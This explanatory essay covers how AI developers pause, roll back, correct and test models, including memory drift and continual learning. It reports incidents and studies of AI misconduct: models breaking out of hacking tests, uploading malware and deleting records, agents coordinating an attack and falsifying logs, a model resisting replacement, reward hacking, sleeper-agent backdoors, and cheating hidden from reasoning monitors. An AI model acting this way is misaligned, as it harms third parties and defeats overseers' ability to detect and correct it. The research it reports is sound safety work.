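Pausing a training run is technically simple. The saved weights and the training program's records don't change, so work can resume from the same point. But pausing can be expensive and delay other work. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work earlier in the year and stopped developing most new features. A pause can also affect competition. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*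 (2026) pointed out that the pause could put the two companies on different release schedules just as both were preparing to sell shares to the public. So although a developer can always pause, it has a reason to do so late and briefly.

Pausing a model prevents further harm but doesn't undo the harm already done. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its own models, during hacking tests, got into real systems that they had been told were simulated. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used passwords leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, a model deleted a real company's records. Stopping the models did not restore the records or make the passwords secret again, and Anthropic had to contact the people affected,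 as any company would after a break-in.

Records of past runs did help show how far the problem had spread. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. An employer who catches a clerk stealing can also review old files, but not on that scale.

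### Why developers keep old weights

To roll back a model, the developer needs a saved copy of the old version, because repeating the training cannot recreate it, as the reruns by Chang and colleagues showed. The copy is easy to keep. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

Keeping a model available to users is much more expensive than storing its weights, because the company needs computers ready to run it. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025) promises to preserve the weights of every model the company has publicly released, and of every model it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic did not promise to keep them all in service, saying that the cost of doing so grows roughly in proportion to the number of models.

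Anthropic gave four reasons for worrying about retired models. Some users prefer a particular model, and researchers can still learn from old models by comparing them with new ones. Models might also have interests that matter morally, which Anthropic calls its most speculative reason. The fourth reason is safety, because Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced in fictional tests and sometimes misbehaved when the scenario left it no other way to object. Anthropic hopes that models will be less likely to resist retirement if it is not final. When it made the commitment, the company reported no experiments testing whether the promise has this effect.

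Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the whole retirement process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying subscribers can still use it, though the company has not promised the same for later models.

Rolling back to old weights is an incomplete safeguard. The earlier version of the accounts assistant has its own faults, including any that the withdrawn update fixed. If the concealment has been there since the first release, rolling back will not remove it, and the developer will have to train it out.

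### Removing a fault or teaching a model to hide it

Restoring a checkpoint from before the fault leaves no trace of it in the weights. Further training is less certain to remove it, because it starts from a model that already has the fault and rewards different behavior in the cases someone checks.

Suppose graders give the assistant 1 point for a tidy set of accounts and 0.9 for one with an awkward note about Dana's double payment. If they catch it hiding an error, they give it −4. They have time to check every invoice only in short files, which are 30 per cent of the total. The average scores are:

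- always report the error: 0.9;
- always hide it: 0.3 × (−4) + 0.7 × 1 = −0.5;
- report it in short files and hide it in long ones: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.97.

Training against the fault would fix an assistant that always hides errors, but the assistant that scores highest hides them only where nobody looks. Raising the penalty from −4 to −400 would leave its score at 0.97, because it never incurs the penalty. The graders would instead have to check some long files or stop marking down the awkward note.

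*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, a post mainly about a more brain-like kind of AI, argues that a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. *Appendices*, a supplement to an essay on the blog Cold Takes, predicts that if researchers went back and penalised a capable model for misconduct they had discovered late, the model would learn to avoid misconduct that people might later uncover and carry on with the rest. The supplement also considers the objection that early correction might work on a model as it does on children, who are taught not to steal when they are easy to catch and mostly grow up unwilling to steal even when they could get away with it. It doubts this, because training might instil some other habit that happened to go with good scores, and because a model has read a great deal about how training works before anyone starts to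 correct it.

Two experiments show that flaws can stay hidden. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, which did not include the trigger because a real developer would not know it. They also built models that turned hostile when a certain marker appeared in the prompt. Penalising hostile replies to prompts without the marker taught these models to recognise it more precisely, so they looked safer in tests but were just as hostile when it appeared. Both experiments used old models with planted flaws, and flaws don't always survive training. Brief training removed them in the sandbagging game, probably because the corrective example came from the same test on which the models were underperforming.

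*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that cheated on coding tasks and often wrote down its plan to cheat in its reasoning, where a second model could spot it. When the researchers penalised the model strongly enough for such plans, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. They advised developers against putting this kind of pressure on a model's reasoning. Before its freeze in April 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had been doing so by accident in a fraction of its runs, because errors in the training software rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning.

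Fixing the cause of a fault avoids some of this trouble. Anthropic trained a large model on 80 of its own tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations, the trained model tried to break out of its test system, tampered with its own scoring and attacked outside computers. The same model before this training did nothing as severe. If cheating on the tasks causes the wider misconduct, fixing the tasks so that models can't cheat on them should reduce it without teaching the model what graders notice.

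### Ten faults corrected automatically

The most extensive recent evidence that correction can work comes from an experiment in which AI agents did the correcting. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks, with one small open model for each. For up to 48 hours, teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and shared the results.

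The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

A model that goes from 40 to 85 per cent on an honesty test scores 0.75, because it has closed 45 of the 60 missing points. The agents had three to five tests for each fault, and the researchers combined the scores by multiplying them and taking the corresponding root. A method that scored 0.8, 0.8 and 0 gets 0 this way, where an ordinary average would give it 0.53, so a method cannot succeed by fixing the fault in two settings and ignoring it in the third.

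According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In Petri audits, the corrected models did better on almost every fault. But when the agents had only one test to improve on, the result did not generalise. A developer who retrains the assistant only on the case that revealed its fault would probably have the same problem.

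In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 corrected an early checkpoint of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet worked on all ten faults together because fixing one can worsen another. After about 60 hours and some 2,400 training examples, the checkpoint had closed 65 per cent of the gap in Petri, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full training.

These results are for faults that researchers had already described and could measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the corrections survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers would go on to use in training a real model. They checked for lost abilities only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions.

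### Faults that survive because tests miss them

Even when every correction works, the faults nobody found remain. Suppose the assistant has 200 faults. It shows 100 of them in any file and the other 100 only in files that look like real work. The developer's test finds most of the first group and few of the second, so after the developer removes every fault it found, most of those left are in the second group.

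| | Open faults | Situational faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found and removed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Remaining | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Running the same test again finds nothing, although half the faults are still there. Situational faults now make up nine tenths of the total, up from half. There are fewer of them than before, so the correction was worth making, but the clean result makes it look much more effective than it was. The outcome is worse if training sometimes hides a fault instead of removing it. If 20 of the 90 open faults had become situational, the assistant would now have 110 situational faults, more than it started with.

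Some people who expect steady repair to make AI safe compare it with aviation, where investigators find the cause of each crash and inspectors then check other aircraft for it. A satirical reply puts a human in the model's place. A man falls into Hell, where slow-witted demons make him do their office work and beat him for mistakes and escape attempts. He soon stops both. The demons plan to make a million copies of him with superhuman strength, and they aren't worried because beating has solved every problem so far. When he asks whether the copies might obey only until they are strong enough to rebel, a demon beats him for the thought and assumes that has solved the problem.

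The story illustrates that something that learns might adapt to inspections, unlike metal fatigue. But it assumes that the learner already wants to be free, which is the point in dispute. The demons are also worse off than an AI developer, because they can only observe the man's behaviour and never test him in a situation he thinks is real.

Developers can do that with a *held-out test*, one that played no part in the correction. If a held-out test finds half of all faults of either type, it would have found 100 in the assistant before the correction and 50 afterwards, correctly showing that half the faults remained. If the correction had hidden 20 of the faults instead of removing them, the held-out test would find 60 afterwards. But the two tests must not share a blind spot. If the assistant can recognise both as tests, the held-out one will miss the same situational faults.

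A held-out test also loses value as developers use it to make choices. Chen and colleagues used scores on the unseen test to pick which method to examine further, so they treated Petri, which had played no part in any choice, as the final check. They warn that the best of roughly 150 methods looks better than it is. If all 150 were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would typically score about 5 points too high. The researchers confirmed 39 attempts at cheating by the agents among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of these an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score.

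The incidents of 2026 led OpenAI and Anthropic to write new tests. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the hacking test involved in the Hugging Face break-in and gave models an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of runs, and its successor Astra in none. This is better evidence about the fault that OpenAI had just spent weeks correcting than about other faults. Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident and found that the model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so their behaviour in a real one is uncertain.

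Anthropic's audits before release had not detected the problem. None of its tests had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the system was real or simulated. The company has since added such a test, and thinks other gaps probably remain.

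## Agents with memory, tools and a changing environment

When a developer replaces the weights of every deployed assistant, each customer's copy keeps its own notes, and the payments it has already sent are not reversed. Two copies with the same weights can therefore behave differently. This matters little for a chatbot that answers one question and starts afresh, but a great deal for an agent that works through many steps with software tools or an assistant that serves the same customer for months. Copies that keep learning in use pose a separate problem, because their weights can also become different.

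### Two copies after a month

Suppose a building firm and a dental practice install the accounts assistant on the same day. The assistant keeps a file of notes, which the software adds to its context at the start of every session.

In the first week the building firm's copy reports a £12 discrepancy, and the manager replies that he has no time for trivia. The copy writes a note to keep reports short and leave out minor discrepancies. Over the next three weeks it leaves several small errors out of its reports. Nobody complains, so it adds a note that the manager is happy with the new format. The errors stay in the ledger, which becomes harder to check. At the dental practice, the manager thanks her copy for finding a missing receipt, so it notes that she wants to hear about every mistake, and her ledger stays clean.

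At the end of the month, both copies meet a double payment like Dana's. The dental practice's copy reports it in 90 per cent of runs and the building firm's in 30 per cent. The developer has saved both sets of notes and both ledgers, so it can test all four combinations:

| | Building firm's ledger | Dental practice's ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Building firm's notes | 30% | 45% |
| Dental practice's notes | 75% | 90% |

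Changing the notes moves the rate by 45 points with either ledger, and changing the ledger moves it by 15 points with either set of notes, so the notes account for three quarters of the difference between the copies. In a real case the two effects might not simply add up, because a note about minor discrepancies may matter more when the ledger is full of them. An employer with one frank clerk and one silent clerk can't swap their memories to see which clerk changes.

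In the developer's laboratory, with no notes and a tidy test ledger, the assistant might report the payment 85 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent at the building firm. Copies in the same situation would still behave alike, but the developer now has to know what is in each customer's files before it can apply a test result to that customer.

The general name for this build-up is *accumulating context*. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines the resulting shift as a change from p(y | x, ∅), the probabilities of each answer y to a question x with no prior context, to p(y | x, c), the probabilities after some context c. The definition covers context in which another agent tries to change the model's position, and also context that the model gathers through ordinary reading and research, so it includes cases like the building firm's, where nobody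 tried to persuade the assistant to hide errors.

### How far behaviour moves

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured how real users' past conversations affect a model's answers. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot as they normally would, sending 90 queries each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal disputes. Each model answered with an empty context, with a student's conversation history, and with a memory profile, a summary like those many chatbots store about their users. Another model judged whether each reply was too ready to take the user's side.

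The profile raised this over-agreement by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini. For Llama 4 Scout, the profile had no significant effect, but the full history raised over-agreement by 25 per cent. Neither had a significant effect on GPT-5.1. Invented conversations also raised over-agreement, by 15 per cent for Llama and 9 per cent for Gemini, so some of the effect did not depend on the user. The students had all talked to GPT-4.1 Mini, so the other models were continuing from replies they had not written.

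Memory can also cause failures unrelated to pleasing anyone. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant in a medical practice that stores notes on one patient's diabetes treatment. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant includes the first patient's details in its reply. No attacker is involved, and the assistant stores and retrieves the notes as designed.

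Counting such failures over time would give a misleading picture of memory's effect. The researchers had an agent with memory handle 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, dating from the 20 months before August 2001, as the company approached collapse. The agent's failures increased, but so did those of an agent without memory, because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive.

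To separate the two causes, the researchers froze the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and put the same 40 requests to each frozen copy, without letting the agent store anything about them. They also put each request to the same model with no memory. A failure counted as memory's doing only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without memory was safe, and the unsafe content could be traced to something in storage. The measure after ℓ interactions was

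q(ℓ) = (requests with a failure caused by memory) / 40.

This paired test changes the agent's memory. In two invented workplaces, q rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 with memory designs that search the whole history, but usually stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 with a design that uses only recent entries. Shuffling past interactions left most of the rise in place, so their content mattered more than their order.

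These rates are much higher than a user would encounter, because the researchers picked the 40 requests from ones that had already made at least one memory design fail in a pilot run. Requests chosen at random showed the same upward trend at lower rates. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly warns that experiments on memory have not established how common such failures are in deployed systems.

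The change can also be sudden. In one experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), as an agent's memory grew, its safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60. A developer who stopped testing at round 50 would have missed the collapse.

Other evidence suggests that drift often has a limit. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that in rewriting tasks, and in a benchmark with a simulated user, models moved away from the intended behaviour for a while and then levelled off. Reminders partway through the conversation changed the level at which they settled. Drift could level off in this way if, for example, every exchange adds 5 points of drift and the model also corrects a fifth of the drift it already has. The total then settles at 25 points, where each correction also equals 5 points.

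Measured drift also depends on which characters a study includes. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) tested four models in 28-turn conversations in which each played a character. It left out default and mild characters because earlier research had found little drift in them. An assistant that plays no strong character may therefore drift less over a long conversation than studies of role-playing suggest.

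### What a snapshot can hold

To find out why the building firm's copy kept quiet, the developer has to recreate the situation it was in, only part of which consists of files.

| Part of the state | Can someone save it? | What the saved version lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Yes, as text | Nothing, if the log is complete |
| Stored notes | Yes, as dated copies | Nothing, but the assistant may overwrite notes between copies |
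| The assistant's own computer | Yes, if it is a *virtual machine*, a computer simulated in software | Connections to the outside, and logins that have since expired |
| Live services, such as a bank | Only their past replies | Replies to requests the assistant didn't make the first time |
| Other people | No | What they knew, and how they would have responded |
| Other agents | Only if someone controls them all and saves them at the same moment | Agents that belong to anyone else |

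A *snapshot*, or saved virtual machine, lets the developer rerun the assistant's computer from a given minute repeatedly. Past replies from the bank and the manager can be reused only while the assistant repeats its original actions. If the assistant wrote "All payments are in order" in the original run but writes "One invoice was paid twice" in the new one, the log has no reply from the manager to the second message.

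The developer then has to make up the manager's reply, usually by having another model play the manager, as the auditor does in Petri. The developer can try both a patient manager and an angry one. But the simulated manager won't remember that a colleague covered for him last summer, or ring the supplier to check. If the model being tested is capable, it may also recognise that it is in a test.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested memory designs for an AI assistant in invented settings and on real Enron emails. One invented setting, a medical practice, had 13 patients whose stories overlapped, which made it easy for the assistant to find the wrong record. Failure rates were lower on the Enron emails, but the designs ranked in the same order. The invented settings were therefore a fair guide to which design was safer, but they overstated how often it would fail.

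An artificial environment can also make failures easier to spot. In tests of agents that work on a programmer's computer, the researchers planted made-up passwords, each a unique string, and searched for those strings in the agent's replies, the files it wrote and the log of its actions. An agent that leaves a password out of its reply may still leak it into a log, where a plain text search finds it without anyone having to judge whether a leak occurred.

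### Longer tasks, fewer runs

Macar and colleagues could sample 100 continuations from every sentence of the blackmail scenario because the whole situation was text. When each run involves a virtual machine, a simulated manager and a day's work, the number falls. If a developer has a budget B and each run costs c, it can afford B/c runs. The 3/n rule for clean tests then gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about

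3c/B,

so a run that costs ten times as much loosens the bound tenfold. With an invented budget of $10,000:

| Cost of one run | Runs | Failure rate still possible if every run is clean |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 1,000,000 | 3 in a million |
| $1 | 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| $100 | 100 | 3 in 100 |
| $2,000 | 5 | 45 in 100 |

Current tests of agents are small. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested four models on two platforms for agents with tools, using 20 tasks a programmer might delegate, such as checking that a service is running. They put between zero and 20,000 tokens of unrelated material in the agents' memory. In all seven combinations of model and platform they tested, the agents exposed passwords more often as this material increased.

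That consistency is persuasive, but the individual figures are rough. GPT-5.4's highest rate was 0.10 on one platform and 0.30 on the other, or 2 and 6 tasks out of 20. The difference of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.12 if the two sets of results are treated as separate samples, so chance might explain it. Even an agent that passed all 20 tasks could still have a failure rate of 14 per cent. The memories were also short. Students in Jain and colleagues' experiment built up an average of 34,416 tokens in two weeks.

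Snapshots save money because the developer can start just before the decision and pay only for what follows. But with the correlation of 0.8 used earlier for repeated tests, a thousand continuations of the building firm's month give about as much information about other customers as 1.25 independent runs. To estimate how often the assistant goes wrong across all customers, the developer needs many different months, each taken from real records or simulated in full.

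### Twelve hundred agents

Agents are harder to study when they affect one another. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) gave agents opposite sides of a contested policy question. In the five models tested without discussion, every agent kept its side for 20 rounds. When agents discussed the question, groups running on GPT-4.1 stayed divided, those on Claude Sonnet 5 stayed partly divided, and those on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave up their assigned positions. Testing each agent alone would not have revealed these differences.

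The largest real case is the attack by AI agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

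About 95 per cent of the agents ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, yet they played very different roles. One had the same task as the agent that started the board but a much larger budget. It became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work from it, directly or through others. Some agents ran experiments that could have ended their own runs, so that others could learn from the results. At least one declined to take part and in its reasoning called the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of METR's findings on the forum LessWrong.

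The full state of such a group includes every agent's context and computer, the board, and the order in which messages arrived. Resetting one agent to an earlier point does not reset the others. During the incident, some agents' computers reset, which removed recent entries from their records, but the messages they had posted stayed on the board for everyone else.

The investigators had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they could tell when the group switched from solving its tasks to cheating on them, which agents organised the work, and what reasons agents gave for joining an attack that they recognised as outside their task.

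They could make that estimate only because they checked for gaps. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in, held roughly 30 per cent of the activity. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed them and tested its method against 20 exact times. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, in small trials that were easy to notice. OpenAI's switch to a new server on 6 July erased all earlier messages, and METR saw only one transcript from before that date.

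Nobody could re-run the group of agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal model after the incident, and neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could query it. The investigators couldn't test whether the attack would have happened without the coordinator, or if fewer agents had received accidentally impossible tasks. The agreed scope also excluded whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances and how training had produced the behaviour. A LessWrong commenter blamed OpenAI's terms and asked for access like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. Better access would have helped, since encrypting a model doesn't destroy it.

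Even so, repeating the whole run would have taken a lot of compute. Restarting one agent several times from its transcript would take little, and would show how often it joined the attack, given the board as it stood. But once it posted something new, the other agents would have to be running to reply. METR describes many of the transcripts as millions of tokens long. If the average were 5 million, one repeat with 1,200 agents would take 6 billion tokens. Bringing the upper bound on the probability of a second attack below 5 per cent would take 59 repeats without an attack, or 354 billion tokens.

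The 1,200 agents on one board provide fewer than 1,200 independent tests. If the correlation between any two agents' decisions to join was 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,200/(1 + 1,199 × 0.5), or about 2.

### What full logs are worth

One could reply that a complete log still holds more than anyone learns about a person. If 700 employees had attacked another company, investigators would have their emails and interviews with people who had forgotten things or had reasons to lie. METR had what most of the agents wrote to themselves as they acted.

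Stored memory can be inspected in the same way. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that looks at which notes an agent has retrieved and predicts, before the agent replies, whether they will lead to a failure. A manager can't see which memories come to a clerk's mind before the clerk answers. The monitor caught 97 per cent of the failures in the medical practice and 98 per cent in the other invented workplace, a university registrar's office, but its other scores imply that about half of its alarms were false.

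The reply is right about what happened, as long as somebody can read the logs. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, mostly to have AI agents read them. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that some of their analysis was deliberately misleading. METR thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no team of people could have read the material in the days available.

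Logs are much less of an advance in explaining why the attack happened. The log records one outcome, just as a clerk's file does. An agent's stated reason for joining may also not be what made it join, as the statements about survival in the blackmail scenario showed. For a single assistant, the developer can change the notes and run the month's last day again. To do the same for a group, the developer would have to save every agent and the board at regular intervals, and keep the model secure but available to investigators. Investigators could then restart the group from the hour before the coordinator arrived, leave the coordinator out, and count how often the other agents still attacked.

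## Learning after release and the loss of identical copies

The building firm's copy of the assistant stopped mentioning small errors because of notes it had written. The developer could read those notes and delete them to restore the original assistant. If the assistant instead adjusted its own weights every night to make replies the manager liked more likely, the same lesson would be stored somewhere in billions of numbers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) compares deleting a document to fixing a reference, and removing a habit from the weights to brain surgery that nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

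*Continual learning* means changing a model's weights after release, based on what it encounters in use. Some researchers, including Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), use the term more broadly. Their paper also covers long contexts and stored notes, which are already common, and describes weight changes after release as still under research. When identical copies learn separately, their weights come to differ, which is called *weight divergence*. The building firm's copy and the dental practice's copy would then act differently even with the same notes and ledger, and a test of one would no longer count as a test of the other.

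### Four ways to keep a model learning

How much copy uniformity survives depends on where the updates go.

According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), most providers update deployed language models every few weeks or months rather than after each conversation. Every customer gets the same new weights, and the developer can test them before release.

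With a *separate add-on for each user*, training changes only a small extra file and leaves the shared weights as they are. The usual technique, LoRA, adds the product of two thin grids of numbers, B and A, to a large grid of weights W, giving W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An add-on with an inner dimension of 16 holds 131,072, less than 1 per cent as many. Removing the add-on restores the original model exactly. But if the developer repairs W, the repair may not work equally well for every user, because each add-on was trained to fit the old W.

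When an AI system keeps learning during use, each instance changes its own full set of weights. Replacing the weights to fix every copy would then also erase what each copy has learned.

The developer can also merge many learners into one. Each instance learns for a day, then the developer combines the changes, perhaps by averaging them, and sends the result to every instance. The copies are identical again, but tests of the separate learners don't cover the merged model. For example, if the strength of a habit of concealment is the product of two weights, one learner could end the day with weights of 2 and 0 and another with 0 and 2, so neither has the habit. Averaging them gives weights of 1 and 1, whose product is 1, so the merged model does have the habit.

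Merging can also spread a fault that one copy picked up. The post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that agents that learn on the job will share memories or weight updates, because learning separately is inefficient. It warns that undesirable goals could spread between instances this way.

| Arrangement | Copy uniformity | Re-running an old case | What a test covers | Rollback | Correcting every copy |
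|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic central updates | Holds within each version | Needs the version in use that day | Every copy, until the next version | Restores the previous version | One replacement |
| Add-on for each user | Holds for the shared weights only | Needs that user's add-on from that day | The shared weights without add-ons | Removes the add-on and its learning | Replace the shared weights, then check every add-on |
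| Weights that change during use | Ends at the first update | Needs a full copy of that instance's weights | The release, and whichever instance the developer tests | Erases the instance's learning | No single replacement keeps the learning |
| Learners merged into one | Returns at each merge | Needs the instance's own weights if it happened between merges | The merged model, until the copies learn again | Loses everyone's learning since the earlier merge | One replacement, which also discards learning since the last merge |

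### What a test at release supports later

Write θ₀ for the weights at release and uᵢ(s) for the change that instance i makes at its s-th update. After t updates, its weights are

θᵢ(t) = θ₀ + uᵢ(1) + uᵢ(2) + … + uᵢ(t).

Let f(θ) be the rate at which a model with weights θ hides errors in a fixed set of cases. Tests before release estimate f(θ₀), but the customer relies on f(θᵢ(t)). The only connection between them is

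f(θᵢ(t)) ≤ f(θ₀) + D(t),

where D(t) is the most that t updates could raise the rate. Without a value for D(t), the release tests set no limit on an instance that has learned anything.

Ten thousand tests without a failure limit the assistant's failure rate at release, f(θ₀), to about 3 in 10,000. Suppose one night's learning could raise the rate by at most 1 in 10,000. After 30 nights the limit would be 33 in 10,000, and after a year it would be 368 in 10,000. The assistant might have become more honest, but the release tests couldn't show it. The developer also has no way of knowing that a night's learning raises the rate by at most 1 in 10,000.

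One proposal from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is a *drift bound*, a rule that a deployed model must stay within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. The easiest distance to measure is between the two sets of weights. It limits behaviour only through a further inequality,

f(θ) − f(θ₀) ≤ L × ‖θ − θ₀‖,

where ‖θ − θ₀‖ is the distance and L is the steepest rate at which behaviour can change with the weights anywhere in that region. Nobody knows L for a large model, and there is good evidence that it can be enormous.

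Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, worked with models whose weights the publisher had rounded to a few possible values to save space. During new learning, they kept each weight within the range that rounds to its published value, so rounding the updated model again gives back the published file. Within these limits, the direction of a change mattered far more than its size. Random changes a quarter as large as the limits allow raised the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, only from 11.34 to 11.39. When the researchers forced the weights from a failed training run into the same limits, the perplexity was about 2.1 million.

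The share of weights changed doesn't reliably show how much a model's behaviour has changed. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights and raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Liu and colleagues found that issuing a newly rounded file lowered scores on standard tests by about 0.8 points, whether it changed 1.2 or 34.6 per cent of the stored values. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that limiting weight changes alone doesn't stop a model's activations from shifting, and proposes limiting both.

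A useful bound therefore has to come from observing behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose putting copies through long simulated deployments before release, pausing their learning at intervals to test them. They would then train a monitor on the results to forecast how a deployed instance will change.

Two problems could make it hard to predict how a system will change as it learns after release. First, small differences between copies may grow. If the difference between two copies doubled at every update, ten updates would multiply it by 1,024, and no forecast would stay accurate for long. Second, a system may have several stable end states. One copy might become frank with its managers while another learns to stay silent, and a simulation in which every manager is grateful for frankness would never show the silent one. Nobody yet knows how common either problem is. A single example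 would show that a system has the problem, but no number of well-behaved runs can rule it out.

### Ordinary training erodes tested behaviour

Studies from 2023 onwards found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data could weaken its refusals, and Fraser and colleagues later confirmed this. Most of this work trained the model only once, but a model that learns after release is trained repeatedly.

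In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) took Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model that its developer had trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned it on medicine, then law, then programming, with 5,000 ordinary examples of each. Their safety score averages three percentages that measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, how truthful its answers are, and how free they are of social bias. They later extended the sequence to finance and science.

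| Training method | At release | Medicine | Law | Programming | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| A tenth of the data replaced by safety examples | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Standard fine-tuning lowered the score by 47.8 points over the first three subjects, with a larger drop at each step. The score ended between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six possible orders of those subjects. Meanwhile, the average score on the three subjects rose from 38.2 to 62.7 and general knowledge slipped only from 46.1 to 44.8, so a developer who checked only whether the model was getting better at its job would have considered the training a success.

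SafeAnchor works in three steps:

1. Use 500 example exchanges to find the directions in the add-on's weights that most affect safe replies. About eight directions per layer accounted for 90 per cent of the effect.
2. During training, remove the part of each update that lies along those directions, much as ablation removes a direction from the activations. The method relaxes this rule in layers where safety matters less.
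3. After each subject, put 200 harmful requests to the model. If its refusal rate has fallen by more than 5 per cent, train it briefly on safe examples.

This kept 93 per cent of the original safety score over three subjects and lowered scores on the subjects by 1.3 points. The 200 requests come from the same collection as part of the final test, which may make the method look better than it is, though the third step added only 1.5 points. The models are small and date from 2023, and the safety score still fell by about two points per subject. Each subject also involved far more material than an accounts assistant would encounter in a night, so learning one subject isn't equivalent to a day of use.

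Other researchers change how training examples are chosen. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes the damage to the weight changes that harmless examples produce, and proposes selecting examples by their gradients instead of their content.

Further training doesn't always lower safety scores. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters retrained two open models for legal, tax and journalistic work. The smaller model rose from 78.5 to 98.5 on political neutrality and from 48.7 to 56.3 on robustness, and stayed level on adversarial tests. The larger one also gained on neutrality, but its robustness fell from 66.7 to 60.3 and its adversarial score from 95.9 to 93.4. The company chose the data, trained the models towards its own values and tested them as it went. An assistant that learns from whatever pleases the manager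 of a building firm lacks these protections.

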